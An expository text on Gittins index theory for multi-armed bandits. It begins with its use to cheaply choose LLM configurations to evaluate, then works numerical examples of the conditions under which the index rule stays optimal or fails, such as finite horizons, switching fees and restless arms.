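A recent application combines a box that opens in stages with normal beliefs. Someone who wants to use a large language model for a task has many candidate configurations, each consisting of a model, a prompt and settings such as how random the answers should be. Testing every configuration on every question of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is expensive. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* introduces a method called GittinsEval that chooses which configuration to test next. Each configuration is an arm:

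- The state is the current estimate of its average score, together with the number of batches of questions it has answered.
- Advancing it means running one more batch. The reward is minus the cost of the batch.
- The estimate then moves by a normally distributed amount with mean zero, whose variance depends only on the number of batches so far.
- When the configuration has answered every question, it becomes an open box, and the prize is its score on the whole benchmark.

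The general-purpose prior for the score has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. With batches of eight questions, the change in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.15 from the first batch and 0.08 from the second.

The method always tests the configuration with the highest index. When that configuration has already answered every question, the method stops and recommends it, just as Pandora stops when an open box has the highest index. The accompanying theorem states that, among policies that recommend a fully tested configuration, this one maximizes the expected score of the recommended configuration minus the total cost of testing. The theorem assumes that scores follow the normal model, configurations are independent, and batch sizes and costs are fixed in advance.

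People may want a recommendation earlier, so GittinsEval can also recommend a partly tested configuration at any time. It picks the one with the highest estimate minus one standard deviation. This is like taking a half-open box, which the theorem doesn't cover. Subtracting the standard deviation makes early recommendations steadier. In one run on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the recommended configuration changed 38 times with the subtraction and 139 times without it.

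The experiments replayed stored answers from four benchmarks. GittinsEval often found a configuration nearly as good as the best at 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything. On GSM8K, with 122 configurations and 1,000 questions, that averages about 10 to 20 questions per configuration. The stopping rule typically ended testing at 1% to 10% of the full cost.

The size of the saving depends on how the user weighs cost against quality. In the version where every question costs the same, the experiments used a penalty of 0.0001 points of score per question, so testing one configuration on 1,000 questions counted as much as losing ten percentage points of accuracy. The study chose this penalty partly by using tests on the same benchmarks. A user who cares more about accuracy would set a lower penalty and test for longer.

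The advantage over other methods also varied. When costs were equal, a form of Thompson sampling did about as well on GSM8K and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Two methods from Bayesian optimization sometimes did better on subjects with few questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams.

The independence assumption is doubtful for MMLU, where the 1,500 configurations combine 15 models with 100 prompts. A model that does badly with one prompt will probably do badly with others, but GittinsEval updates only the configuration it has just tested. The study lists better use of such correlations as future work.

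## Which assumptions can be weakened with the index rule still optimal?

Weber's proof uses each of the model's eight conditions in a particular step, but several of those steps work under a weaker condition. In those cases, the theorem still holds if one weakens the condition and changes the definition of the index to match.

### Arms that remember their past

In a bandit process, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state. For some arms, they also depend on earlier states. Suppose an arm tosses a fair coin on each of its first two plays, for no reward. The third play gives a reward of 12 if the two results matched and 0 otherwise, and all later plays give 0. A player who knows only that the second toss came up heads can't tell what reward the third play will give.

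The remedy is to compute the index from the arm's whole record. After each play, the index is still the highest ratio defined earlier, but both expectations are conditional on everything observed from the arm so far. At β = 0.9, the coin arm's index starts at 2.11 and rises to 3.72 after the first toss, whatever the result. After the second toss, it is 12 if the results matched and 0 if they differed.

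Varaiya, Walrand and Buyukkoc proved in 1985 that playing the arm with the highest index is still optimal. Mandelbaum then described a policy as a path whose position shows how many times each arm has been played, where each step may depend only on the records up to that point. El Karoui and Karatzas used this description in 1993 to extend Whittle's proof. In *Multi-armed bandits in discrete and continuous time* (1998), Kaspi and Mandelbaum proved the result for both cases with one approach.

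The theorem still holds because Weber's argument relies only on the sequence of an arm's indices and the fact that a pause doesn't change what the arm does next. *The Gittins Index Is Optimal for Dynamic Allocation with Conditionally Independent Filtrations* (Wang, 2023) shows that replacing an arm's rewards with its prevailing charges doesn't change the value of the problem. For example, the coin arm's charge is 2.11 for the first two plays, and for the third if the tosses matched. The expected discounted total of these charges is 2.11 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81/2) = 4.86, which equals the expected discounted reward, 0.81 × 12/2.

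Each arm's index can still be computed separately, but this can take a long time, because an arm with two possible results per play has over a million possible sequences of results after 20 plays.

### Plays that last a random time

The basic model has steps of equal length. Suppose instead that a play lasts a random time, whose distribution may depend on the arm's state, and that the player can choose again only when the play ends. Probabilists call such an arm semi-Markov. If T is the total length of the plays before the player stops, the index becomes

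G = max over stopping times of E[discounted reward] / E[(1 − β^T)/(1 − β)].

For a whole number of steps, the denominator is the familiar sum 1 + β + … + β^(T−1).

Suppose a long project pays 10 at its start and takes exactly two steps, while a short one pays 5.3 and takes one step. Neither pays anything afterward. At β = 0.9 the long project has an index of 10/1.9 = 5.26, below the short one's 5.3, so the short one should go first. Now let the long project take either one step or three, with equal probability. Its average length is still two steps, but its expected discounted length falls to (1 + 2.71)/2 = 1.855, which raises its index to 5.39 and puts it first. Discounting gives the third step less weight than the second, so the chance of saving the second step outweighs the equal chance of adding a third.

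Weber's argument requires only that a delay of d multiplies everything after it by β^d, where d need not be a whole number. Tsitsiklis wrote his short proof for semi-Markov arms.

Noba, Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Multi-Armed Bandits Under Random Intervention Times*, study arms that change continuously while the player can switch only at random moments. In one of their examples, a base station charges wireless sensors one at a time. Traffic on a shared radio band makes the length of each session random, and a disconnected sensor sleeps and keeps its charge. Session lengths don't depend on the battery level, so the expected discounted length of a session cancels from the numerator and denominator of the index.

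Suppose also that the reward rises with the arm's level, and that an arm that starts higher never ends up lower. The best stopping rule is then to leave the arm at the first switching moment when its level is at or below where it started. If the level's changes over equal periods are independent and have the same distribution, the index at level x is the average reward at x + y, where y has the same distribution for every x, so a single distribution gives all of an arm's indices.

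How often the player can switch matters a good deal. Take an arm whose reward equals its level, and let the level follow Brownian motion with a variance of 1 per hour and no drift. With 10% discounting per hour and exponentially distributed waits between switching moments, the index exceeds the current level by:

- 0.62 if the player can switch every ten hours on average
- 1.51 if the player can switch every hour
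- 1.96 if the player can switch every six minutes
- 2.18 if the player can switch at any time

The option to leave a falling arm is worth more to someone who can use it sooner.

### New arms that arrive

No new arms join the basic family over time. Wu and Zhou (2013), in *Open Bandit Processes with Uncountable States and Time-Backward Effects*, drop this restriction by treating every state as a type of arm. Playing an arm replaces it with a random, finite set of arms, which contains the played arm in its new state and any arms that arrived during the play.

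An arm's index is now the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that a player can achieve by starting with that arm alone, choosing freely among its descendants, and stopping at will. In 1981, Whittle proved the index rule optimal for finitely many types. Wu and Zhou's proof also covers infinitely many types, which is needed for scheduling problems where a job's processing time can be any positive number.

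The proof extends to arriving arms because the descendants of different arms never affect one another. Suppose the player plays every arm, including new arrivals, until no arm has an index above some number x. The time this takes is the sum of the times that each original arm and its descendants would need separately, and these times are independent. The expected discount factor at the end is therefore a product with one factor per original arm, as in Whittle's proof for a fixed family. Arrivals may depend on which arm the player is advancing but not on the time of day, so the result doesn't cover arrivals that increase at rush hour.

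Queues are the main application. Suppose a repair shop has one worker, who finishes each job before starting another, and each unfinished job costs c per hour. With a discount rate of q per hour, a job already in the shop that is finished at time T has a total discounted cost of c/q − (c/q)e^(−qT). The first term is the same under every policy, so minimizing the cost is equivalent to maximizing a reward of c/q for each finished job. When q is small, ranking jobs by their index without arrivals amounts to ranking them by c × μ, where μ is the number of such jobs the worker could finish per hour. This is the "cμ rule" in queueing theory.

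Suppose a type A job costs 2 per hour of waiting and takes 15 minutes on average, and a type B job costs 3 per hour of waiting and takes 30 minutes. Then cμ is 8 for A and 6 for B, so the worker should do A first, although B costs more per hour.

Now suppose one A job arrives every hour on average. Doing a B job and then clearing the A jobs that arrive meanwhile takes 0.5/(1 − 0.25) = 0.667 hours, in which the worker finishes 0.667 A jobs. This removes an hourly cost of 3 + 0.667 × 2 = 4.33, so B's ratio is 4.33/0.667 = 6.5. Arrivals narrow the gap between the types but don't reverse the order, as long as the worker can keep up.

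The queue mentioned earlier, whose customers may rejoin as a different type, is known as Klimov's problem. Tsitsiklis's proof extends to it, and Bertsimas and Niño-Mora solve it and ordinary bandits with the same algorithm. The indices can no longer be computed one arm at a time, because the types have to be ranked together, from the highest index down. The ranking still doesn't depend on how many customers are waiting.

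### Idle arms that multiply the reward

Normally a reward doesn't depend on the states of idle arms. P. Nash relaxed this assumption in 1980. In Nash's "generalized bandit problem", each arm has a positive factor Q that depends on its state, and the reward for playing an arm is its own reward R times the factors of all the other arms. An advertising campaign might work this way, since it raises what a company's other activities earn.

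Dividing each arm's reward by its own factor recovers the earlier model. The product of all the factors then multiplies every reward, and it changes only through the arm being played. A play that moves that arm's factor from Q to Q′ multiplies the weight of later rewards by βQ′/Q instead of β, just as a play of a different length would. At β = 0.9, a play that raises the factor by 20% multiplies the weight by 1.08, which corresponds to a length of −0.73 steps.

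The new index divides the expected discounted reward until stopping by E[Q(now) − β^τ Q(after τ plays)], which can be negative. Nash claimed that the player should then play arms with negative indices before all others. Wu and Zhou report that this became a common belief, and they disprove it with a counterexample.

Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 and has a factor of 1. Arm 2 gives rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and each play multiplies its factor by 1/β². At β = 0.9, arm 2 always has a negative index, so Nash's rule plays it forever and earns 1.82. (Wu and Zhou's formula gives 2.25 because of a wrong sign in an exponent, but the conclusion is the same.) Playing arm 1 forever earns 10. Playing arm 2 ten times and then arm 1 forever earns 30.5, and switching later earns still more, so no policy is best.

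Wu and Zhou show that the index rule is again optimal if the expected value of βQ′ is below Q by at least a fixed percentage on every play. At β = 0.9, this means the factor Q may rise by less than 11% on average, though a single play may raise it by more. One can compute the indices separately for each arm.

### Arms with a shared past

Wang weakens the assumption that the arms are independent to conditional independence given their shared history. For two arms, what the player would learn from playing only arm 1 must be independent of what they would learn from playing only arm 2, given what they know before playing either. The same must hold from any later stage.

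Suppose a virus has a mild and a severe strain, equally common, and a doctor has two drugs. The belief about each drug's cure rate is Beta(4, 1), with mean 0.8, against the mild strain and Beta(1, 4), with mean 0.2, against the severe strain. The two cure rates are independent given the strain, but they are dependent across outbreaks because the drugs tend to do well or badly together. If a laboratory identifies the strain before the first patient arrives, Wang's condition holds and the index rule is optimal.

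If nobody identifies the strain, the condition fails. A cure with drug 1 raises the probability of the mild strain from 0.5 to 0.8, which raises the chance that drug 2 cures the next patient from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, even though nobody has used drug 2.

The extension is therefore smaller than the phrase "dependent arms" suggests, since playing one arm still can't improve the predictions for another. Weber's proof uses independence to guarantee this. Wang shows that, under this condition, a game on one arm that is fair for a player who sees only that arm is also fair for a player who knows everything about the other arms. El Karoui and Karatzas had found one optimal strategy under the same condition in 1997, in continuous time. Wang proves in discrete time that every index policy is optimal. The player still computes the index for each arm separately, using whatever they know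 at the start.

### Probabilities that are themselves uncertain

The model assumes that the player knows each arm's transition probabilities, or at least has a single prior. A cautious player may instead have a set of plausible probabilities for each arm and judge every plan by the worst of them. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2021), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, define a robust index for this player. They work with costs, but in terms of rewards it is

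G = max over stopping times of the lowest value, over all plausible probabilities, of E[discounted reward] / E[discounted time].

For example, an arm pays nothing on its first play, which reveals whether it will pay 10 or 0 on every later play. The player knows only that the probability of 10 is between 0.3 and 0.5. At β = 0.9, the robust index uses 0.3 and is 27/3.7 = 7.30. For a player sure that the probability is 0.4, the index is 36/4.6 = 7.83. If another arm always pays 7.5, a player using the robust index never tries the uncertain arm, but the player sure of 0.4 tries it first.

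One can compute the robust index separately for each arm, but the resulting policy is not optimal in the usual worst-case sense. Caro and Gupta had already noticed this for arms with finitely many states. In the usual dynamic programming equation for worst cases, an imaginary opponent looks at all the arms before picking the worst probabilities at each step, so the worst case for one arm can depend on the states of the others.

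Cohen and Treetanthiploet prove a weaker property, which they call C-optimality. Roughly, the index policy minimizes a player's worst-case net cost when the player receives a particular schedule of payments, each fixed one step in advance. These payments are the prevailing charges under the index policy.

When policies are compared by ordinary expected values, a payment that is the same under every policy never changes which policy is best, so C-optimality would be the same as plain optimality. When they are compared by their worst cases, such a payment can change the choice. Suppose plan H has an expected cost between 5 and 6, plan G has one between 2 and 7, and any combination is possible. In the worst case H costs 6 and G costs 7, so a player who compares worst cases picks H. Now suppose the player will receive the average of the two costs, whichever plan they choose. The net cost of H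 is then (H − G)/2, which is at worst (6 − 2)/2 = 2, and the net cost of G is (G − H)/2, which is at worst (7 − 5)/2 = 1, so the player picks G.

Much of Weber's proof still holds. Net of the charges, every policy has a worst-case cost of at least zero, and the index policy's is exactly zero. The index policy also meets the lowest charges first, which is best when the player is minimizing costs. The original proof adds these two results together, but that step can fail here. Different probabilities may be worst for each part, so the worst case of the sum can be better than the sum of the separate worst cases.

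Cohen and Treetanthiploet simulated 10,000 plays of a bandit with 50 arms, each with an unknown chance of costing $1 when played. The player used an interval of plausible chances for each arm, which narrowed as data arrived. At β = 0.9999, a moderately wide interval lowered the typical regret and its variation between runs. Too wide an interval made the player settle early, often on an arm that wasn't the best.

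### Letting the discount factor approach 1

Some decision makers don't want to discount at all. Katehakis and Rothblum (1996), in *Finite State Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, treat this as a limit. They divide the index by 1 − β and write it as a series in the interest rate ρ = (1 − β)/β:

G/(1 − β) = m₋₁/ρ + m₀ + m₁ρ + m₂ρ² + …

The leading coefficient m₋₁ is the highest undiscounted ratio of expected total reward to expected number of plays. In the four-state arm from Chakravorty and Mahajan, states 3, 1, 2 and 4 have indices of 30, 21.25, 20.37 and 13.24 at β = 0.75. As β approaches 1, the indices approach 30, 22.2, 21.2 and 17.0.

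The last number, 17.0, is also the arm's long-run average reward. Once the arm has visited state 4, its prevailing charge stays at 17.0. A player with several copies of this arm therefore can't average more than 17.0 in the long run, and can achieve that by playing a single copy forever. The long-run average is so easy to maximize that sharper criteria are useful.

The two rows of known rewards show how the criteria differ. Both rows end in zeros, so every policy has a long-run average of 0, even one that never touches row B. Average-overtaking optimality compares running totals, averaged over time. Under this criterion, ignoring row B is not optimal because it leaves the total 37 too low forever, but all orders that finish both rows are equally good. Sensitive-discount optimality requires a policy to be best for every β close enough to 1. The optimal order then starts with five rewards from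 row A, because row A's highest average is 38/5 = 7.6 and row B's is 28/4 = 7.

To find such policies, the player ranks the arms by m₋₁, breaks ties by m₀, then by m₁, and so on. Each arm's coefficients depend on that arm alone. Katehakis and Rothblum prove that two coefficients are enough for the best long-run average and three for average-overtaking optimality. Sensitive-discount optimality may need many more, but always finitely many. A player who stays with the chosen arm until its round ends needs one coefficient fewer in each case.

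These results assume finitely many states. For an arm with a Beta belief, the index approaches 1 from every state as β approaches 1, because the success probability might be close to 1 and a patient enough player can wait to find out. The limit therefore can't rank such arms, and Kelly's rule of preferring the arm with the fewest failures comes from how fast each index approaches 1.

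## Which changes to the model make the index rule fail?

Weber's proof relies on the facts that no policy makes a profit against the prevailing charges and that the index policy collects the highest charges first. If a change to the model makes either one false, the rule can pick the wrong arm, though people often still use the index as an approximation.

### A fixed number of steps

Suppose a player has two pulls, and a success counts the same on both. Arm 1 either always succeeds or never does, with equal probability. Arm 2 has a 2/7 chance of being an arm that always succeeds and a 5/7 chance of being one that succeeds half the time, so its first pull succeeds with probability 9/14. The example comes from Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt, who published the book *Bandit Problems* in 1985.

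With two pulls left, an arm's index is its highest ratio of expected successes to expected pulls. For both arms, pulling once and continuing only after a success gives the highest ratio.

- Arm 1 then succeeds for certain on the second pull, so its index is (1/2 + 1/2)/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, or 0.667.
- Arm 2 then succeeds with probability 13/18 on the second pull, so its index is (9/14 + 9/14 × 13/18)/(1 + 9/14) = 31/46, or 0.674.

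The index rule therefore starts with arm 2, which gives an expected 9/14 + 9/14 × 13/18 + 5/14 × 1/2 = 36/28 successes. Starting with arm 1 gives more, an expected 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 9/14 = 37/28.

The rule fails because an idle arm's index falls as time runs out. With one pull left, an arm's index is its chance of success. If the player starts with arm 2, arm 1's index drops from 0.667 to 0.5 while it waits, but if the player starts with arm 1, arm 2's index drops only from 0.674 to 0.643. Under constant discounting, waiting only scales down an arm's later rewards, but a fixed horizon cuts off its last pulls, so the charges an arm can yield depend on when the player gets to it.

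Adding a sure arm that pays 0.67 reverses the choice between the two original arms. Starting with arm 2 is now worth 1.346, the sure arm 1.340, and starting with arm 1 only 1.335. Independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore fails too.

The loss can be far larger than 1/28. Suppose n pulls remain. Arm A gives a reward of n on its nth pull and nothing before that, and arm B gives a reward of 1.1 on its first pull and nothing after that. Their indices are 1 and 1.1, so the rule pulls B first. That leaves too few pulls to finish A, and the player gets 1.1 instead of n.

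Tor Lattimore's *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* contains a similar two-pull example with normal rewards and noise of variance 1. The beliefs about the means of arms 1 and 2 are N(0, 1) and N(m, 1/2), respectively. Their indices are 0.195 and m + 0.113, so the index rule starts with arm 2 when m exceeds 0.082, but the best policy does so only when m exceeds 0.116. At m = 0.1, the index rule has an expected total reward of 0.318, compared with 0.335 for starting with arm 1.

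Banks and Sundaram cite Berry and Fristedt's result that the theorem holds in general only for geometric discounting, where each step's weight is a constant multiple of the previous one.

When a problem is too large for working backward, the finite-horizon index is a practical substitute, and Lattimore could compute it for horizons of around 10,000 pulls. In simulations with two arms and short horizons, its results were almost indistinguishable from the best policy's. Its regret is also guaranteed to grow at most logarithmically with the horizon. For an arm with belief variance 1 and m pulls left, the index exceeds the mean by at most √(2 ln(m/(ln m)^1.5)). This bound is 2.83 with 1,000 pulls left and 1.45 with ten.

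If the player doesn't know the horizon, one could put a prior on it. A constant chance of ending at each step gives ordinary discounting again. Lattimore considers a power-law prior more natural but much harder to analyze. It gives more probability to very long horizons.

The index rule can also fail when the player can foresee an interruption, even with an infinite horizon. Suppose β = 0.9, job A takes two steps and pays 11 at the end, and job B takes one step and pays 5. Their indices are 5.21 and 5, so the index rule puts A first. But if a very valuable job will arrive at the next step and occupy the machine for five steps, starting A earns nothing until the machine is free again. Excluding the valuable job's reward, the total discounted reward is 8.24 if A goes first and 10.26 if B does. Scully and Terenin note that the index rule's optimality with random arrivals doesn't carry over to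 arbitrary ones.

### Arms that reveal something about each other

Suppose one of two arms always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. At β = 0.9, either arm judged alone has an index of 10/11, or about 0.909, because a player who pulls it once and stays only if it pays has an expected discounted reward of 5 over an expected discounted time of 5.5.

If there is also a sure arm that pays 0.92, the index rule pulls it forever and earns 9.2. But one pull of either uncertain arm identifies the good one. With probability 1/2 the player has found it and earns 10. Otherwise the player switches to the other arm and earns 9, so the average is 9.5.

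The proof fails here because a gambler can now make a profit against fair charges. The gambler pays 10/11 per pull of arm 1 and, by stopping after a 0, breaks even on average. But a 0 also shows that arm 2 always pays 1, and its owner still charges only 10/11 per pull.

Such dependence is typical in Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best input to a function that is expensive to evaluate. Engineers use it, for example, to tune the settings of a machine learning system, where each trial requires a full training run. Scully and Terenin show that if the goal is to maximize the best value found minus the cost of the trials, Bayesian optimization is Pandora's problem with correlated boxes. Each setting is a box, and a trial changes the belief about similar settings.

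They recommend recomputing every box's index from the current belief after each trial. Suppose a trial costs 1, and the belief about one setting's result is normal with mean 80 and standard deviation 10. The setting's index, or reservation price, is 89.0. A good result from a nearby setting might change the belief to mean 84 and standard deviation 5. The index then falls to 86.5, even though the expected result has risen, because there is less left to discover.

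This procedure uses what past trials revealed about other settings but ignores what the next trial will reveal about them. It would therefore still choose the sure arm in the example with the two linked arms. In the experiments that Scully and Terenin reproduce, it was among the best methods on two of three benchmark functions and competitive on the third, whether trial costs were equal or varied. They don't have a theorem on how far it can fall short of the best policy.

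### A fee for changing arms

Suppose the player pays a fee c for each switch to a different arm. If two arms are identical and the player is already using one, staying with it is better than switching, so an index must at least depend on whether the arm is in use. Banks and Sundaram therefore give each arm two indices, one for when it is in use and one for when it is idle. Each can depend on everything about that arm, including the fee, but on nothing about the others. They prove that no rule based on such indices is optimal in every family, even if the fee is the same for all arms.

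The proof needs only two kinds of arms, sure arms and what we can call p-arms. With probability p, a p-arm pays 1 on every pull, and otherwise it pays 0 on every pull, so one pull reveals which kind of payoff it gives. The table uses their numbers, with β = 1/2, a fee of 1/2, and p-arms with p = 3/17 and p = 27/50. The two sure arms in the table show the contradiction.

| Arm in use | Idle arm | Value of staying for now | Value of switching now |
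| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure arm paying 0.301 | p = 27/50 | 0.6020 | 0.6035 |
| Sure arm paying 0.301 | Sure arm paying 0.551 | 0.6020 | 0.6020 |
| p = 3/17 | Sure arm paying 0.551 | 0.6008 | 0.6020 |
| p = 3/17 | p = 27/50 | 0.5918 | 0.5800 |

An optimal index would have to rank the idle 27/50-arm above the sure arm in use. The sure arm in use ties with the idle sure arm paying 0.551, which ranks above the 3/17-arm in use. A player following the index would therefore switch from the 3/17-arm to the 27/50-arm, but staying is better. In the paper's calculation, the index is 3/10 for the 3/17-arm in use and 93/308, or about 0.302, for the idle 27/50-arm.

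The comparisons conflict because it is worth paying the fee to return to some arms but not to others. A player who leaves the sure arm and finds that the 27/50-arm pays 0 goes back, since the sure arm is worth 0.602 and the fee is 0.5. A player who leaves the 3/17-arm never returns, because it is worth only 0.353. The fee for returning therefore matters only in the first case, and a number computed from a single arm can't account for that difference.

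A fee for leaving an arm also makes the index rule fail. Replacing a leaving fee of d with an extra entry fee of d plus an income of (1 − β)d for every step on the arm leaves the discounted total unchanged, apart from the fee for leaving the initial arm. However, the index rule still holds if the fee is paid only on the first use of an arm, as with Pandora's boxes.

Glazebrook and Minty (2009), in *A Generalized Gittins Index for a Class of Multiarmed Bandits*, point out that switching fees make the arms restless in a simple way, because an arm's state includes whether it is in use, and this changes as soon as the player moves to another arm. They compute one index for each arm when it is in use and another when it is idle, and use these indices as a heuristic.

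### Arms that change while idle

Suppose a workshop has room for either a worker or a machine each day. The worker produces 10 after a day of rest and 4 after a day of work, and the machine always produces 3. If we computed the worker's index as though a tired worker stayed tired while idle, the index would never fall below 4. Following the index rule, the workshop would then use the worker every day and average 4 in the long run, whereas alternating would average 6.5.

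Peter Whittle proposed an index for restless arms in 1988. In his model, the player advances M of N arms at each step and wants the highest long-run average reward. His derivation of the index has four steps.

1. Relax the problem by requiring the player to advance M arms only on average. This can only raise the best achievable reward, so the relaxed problem gives an upper limit for the original one.
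2. Replace that requirement with a subsidy λ for each arm at each step when it is idle. The subsidy discourages the player from advancing too many arms.
3. Solve the problem separately for each arm, since nothing connects the arms any longer. The aim for each arm is its own rewards plus its subsidies.
4. Define the index of a state as the subsidy at which advancing the arm and leaving it idle are equally good.

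The Whittle rule advances the M arms with the highest Whittle indices. The Whittle index equals the Gittins index when rewards are discounted and idle arms do not change state.

The worker averages 4 by working every day, (10 + λ)/2 by alternating, and λ by resting every day. Working every day is best when λ is below −2, alternating when λ is between −2 and 10, and resting when λ is above 10. The index is therefore 10 for the rested worker and −2 for the tired one. The machine's index of 3 lies between these, so the Whittle rule alternates between the worker and the machine, which is optimal.

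The Whittle index rule isn't optimal in general. Suppose a seller has one crate of cans and one crate of fish, can sell one crate a day, and has a discount factor of β = 0.9. The cans are worth 10 on any day, and the fish are worth 9 today and nothing tomorrow. The Whittle indices are 10 and 9, so the seller starts with the cans and earns 10. Selling the fish first earns 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. The rule fails because the subsidy puts the same value on the seller's time every day, but here that time is scarce today and has no use from the day after tomorrow.

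With many arms, the price of the player's attention should fluctuate less. Whittle conjectured that if M and N grow in a fixed ratio, with a fixed mix of arm types, his index rule's average reward per arm approaches the best possible. Weber and Gideon Weiss showed in 1990 that this is often true but requires conditions. According to Scully and Terenin, newer policies based on similar ideas perform even better under more general conditions.

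The Whittle index also doesn't exist for every arm. It requires that as the subsidy rises, the set of states where the player should leave the arm idle only grows. Whittle called this property indexability. Suppose an arm pays 3 if the player advances it now and nothing afterward, but if left idle for one step, it becomes an arm that pays 1 on every later advance. At β = 0.9, the best discounted totals are:

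| Subsidy | Advance now | Leave idle now | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | Leave idle |
| 2 | 21 | 20 | Advance |
| 4 | 39 | 40 | Leave idle |

More than one subsidy makes the two choices equally good, so no single number can serve as the index.

Weber calls it "somewhat mysterious" which arms are indexable. Dual-speed arms, which follow the same transition law whether advanced or idle but move more slowly when idle, always are. For other arms, Niño-Mora says researchers usually prove indexability by showing that the best policy for one arm is a threshold, such as "advance if the state is above 5", and then that the best threshold moves in only one direction as the subsidy rises. They often assume the first part because it is hard to prove. Niño-Mora's own method instead checks two conditions that together imply both that the guessed form of policy is optimal and that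 the arm is indexable.

The restless problem is very unlikely to have a general solution that is both exact and fast. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that it is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This is true even if the arms move deterministically. Niño-Mora reports that they considered this stronger evidence of difficulty than the better-known NP-hardness.

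Guha and colleagues found a method guaranteed to earn at least about half of the best average reward for a class of problems that includes choosing among radio channels that may be busy or free. Bertsimas and Niño-Mora constructed a series of N linear programs for N arms. The first corresponds to Whittle's relaxation, each later one gives a tighter upper limit on the reward, and the last is exact but exponentially large.

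Sometimes a change of objective avoids restlessness. Suppose a server's operator wants very few jobs to take longer than some limit. A job's urgency then depends on how long it has been in the system, which changes while it waits. Scully and Terenin describe a method that assigns a penalty of γ^L to a job that spends a total time L in the system, with γ above 1. Each time step multiplies the eventual penalty of every unfinished job by γ, just as discounting multiplies every later reward by β, so an index rule still applies. With a suitable γ, and if very long jobs are rare enough, this rule minimizes the chance of extremely long delays. Always serving the job with the least work left gives the shortest average delay, but under these conditions its chance of extreme delays is the worst possible.

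### Several arms at once

The index rule can fail even when the arms are independent and stay frozen while unplayed, if the player advances more than one at a time. Suppose two machines share three jobs, with discount factor β = 0.9. Jobs X and Y each take one step and pay 5. Job Z takes two steps and pays 10 at the end. No job can use both machines at once.

The indices are 5, 5 and 0.9 × 10/1.9 = 4.74, so under the index rule X and Y go first. Z then runs on one machine while the other is idle. The total is 5 + 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 18.1. Starting with X and Z and doing Y on the second step gives 5 + 0.9 × (5 + 10) = 18.5.

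The proof fails at the step that relies on collecting the highest charges first. Job Z has a charge of 4.74 on each of its two steps, and the player can't collect both at once. The index rule collects 5 and 5, then 4.74, then 4.74. The better schedule collects 5 and 4.74 on each of two steps. The index rule does worse because it leaves a single long job for the end.

The loss tends to matter less when plenty of other work keeps the machines busy. Scully and Terenin report several proofs that the index policy is close to optimal for average delay in queues with several servers, including some with quite general arrival patterns.

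Glazebrook and Minty study a more flexible version, in which the player can advance any set of arms at each step that fits within a fixed budget of a resource, such as money or staff. How much of the resource an arm uses depends on the arm and its state. Their index measures the reward an arm can earn per unit of the resource, and it reduces to the Gittins index when every arm uses one unit and there are no switching fees.

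The greedy rule, which adds arms in order of this index, can waste part of the budget. Suppose the budget is 10. One arm has an index of 3 and needs 6 units, and two others each have an index of 2.8 and need 5 units. The greedy rule advances the first arm and leaves 4 units unused. Glazebrook and Minty's alternative multiplies each index by the resource the arm needs and picks the set within the budget that has the highest total. In this example it picks the pair, which totals 28, over the first arm, which totals 18. The alternative did well in their numerical tests, and they also proved that the greedy rule is optimal in the limit for some simple models.

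A player can keep several prizes while still advancing only one arm at a time. Scully and Terenin prove that the index rule is still optimal if the player does this, without discounting, until k arms have finished. The rule also remains optimal under some restrictions on which prizes can be kept together. Suppose each possible road in a network is a box that reveals the road's value, and the planner may build any set of roads that contains no loop. Sahil Singla showed that the planner should always act on the box with the highest index among those whose road would not close a loop. This works because, if all the values were known, picking the most valuable permitted road each time would be optimal.

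### Choices within an arm

Suppose Weitzman's Pandora may take a box unopened and accept whatever it contains, and there are two boxes:

- Box X contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. It costs 1 to open, so its reservation price is 12.
- Box Y contains 17 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. It costs 2 to open, so its reservation price is 13.

If she must open a box before taking it, she should start with Y, because that is worth 9.5 and starting with X is worth 9.25. If she may take a box unopened, she should start with X, since leaving Y for last may save its higher opening fee. Whichever box she opens first, she should take the other unopened if the first is empty. Starting with X is then worth −1 + 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 8.5 = 10.25, and starting with Y is worth −2 + 0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 7 = 10.

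The right way to handle a box now depends on what else is available. Pandora should take X unopened if the alternative is worth less than 2, open it if the alternative is worth between 2 and 12, and leave it alone if the alternative is worth more. The box's charges then depend on which action she chooses, and Weber's proof works only if they don't.

Whittle found a condition under which the index rule remains optimal despite such choices. Each state of an arm must have one action that is best whenever advancing the arm is worthwhile, whatever the alternative is worth. The player can then fix that action for each state and discard the rest, which turns the arm into an ordinary bandit process. A machine with two settings that cause equal wear meets the condition, because the setting that pays more is always better. A box that Pandora may take unopened meets it only if the fee is so high that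 opening is never worthwhile. For X, the fee must be at least 3.5, and X is then a sure prize of 7.

Scully and Terenin report that, without the condition, Fu and colleagues proved the version with optional opening NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to solve every case exactly. Fu and colleagues, and also Hedyeh Beyhaghi and Linda Cai, showed that the best policy has two phases and follows the index rule in the second. The hard part is deciding when to change phases, but a fast algorithm can get as close to the best result as desired.

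A newer approach fixes one action per state even when Whittle's condition fails, and bounds the resulting loss. Suppose Pandora commits to opening Y whenever she chooses it. With no alternative, Y is then worth 6.5 instead of 8.5. Multiplying its prize and fee by 17/13 makes the committed box worth at least as much as the original, whatever the alternative. For X, a factor of 7/6 is enough. Scully and Terenin describe a theorem that if the same factor k works for every arm, the index rule on the committed arms earns at least 1/k of the best possible total. Here k is 17/13, so the guarantee is 76%. The rule actually earns 9.5 out of 10.25, or 93%.
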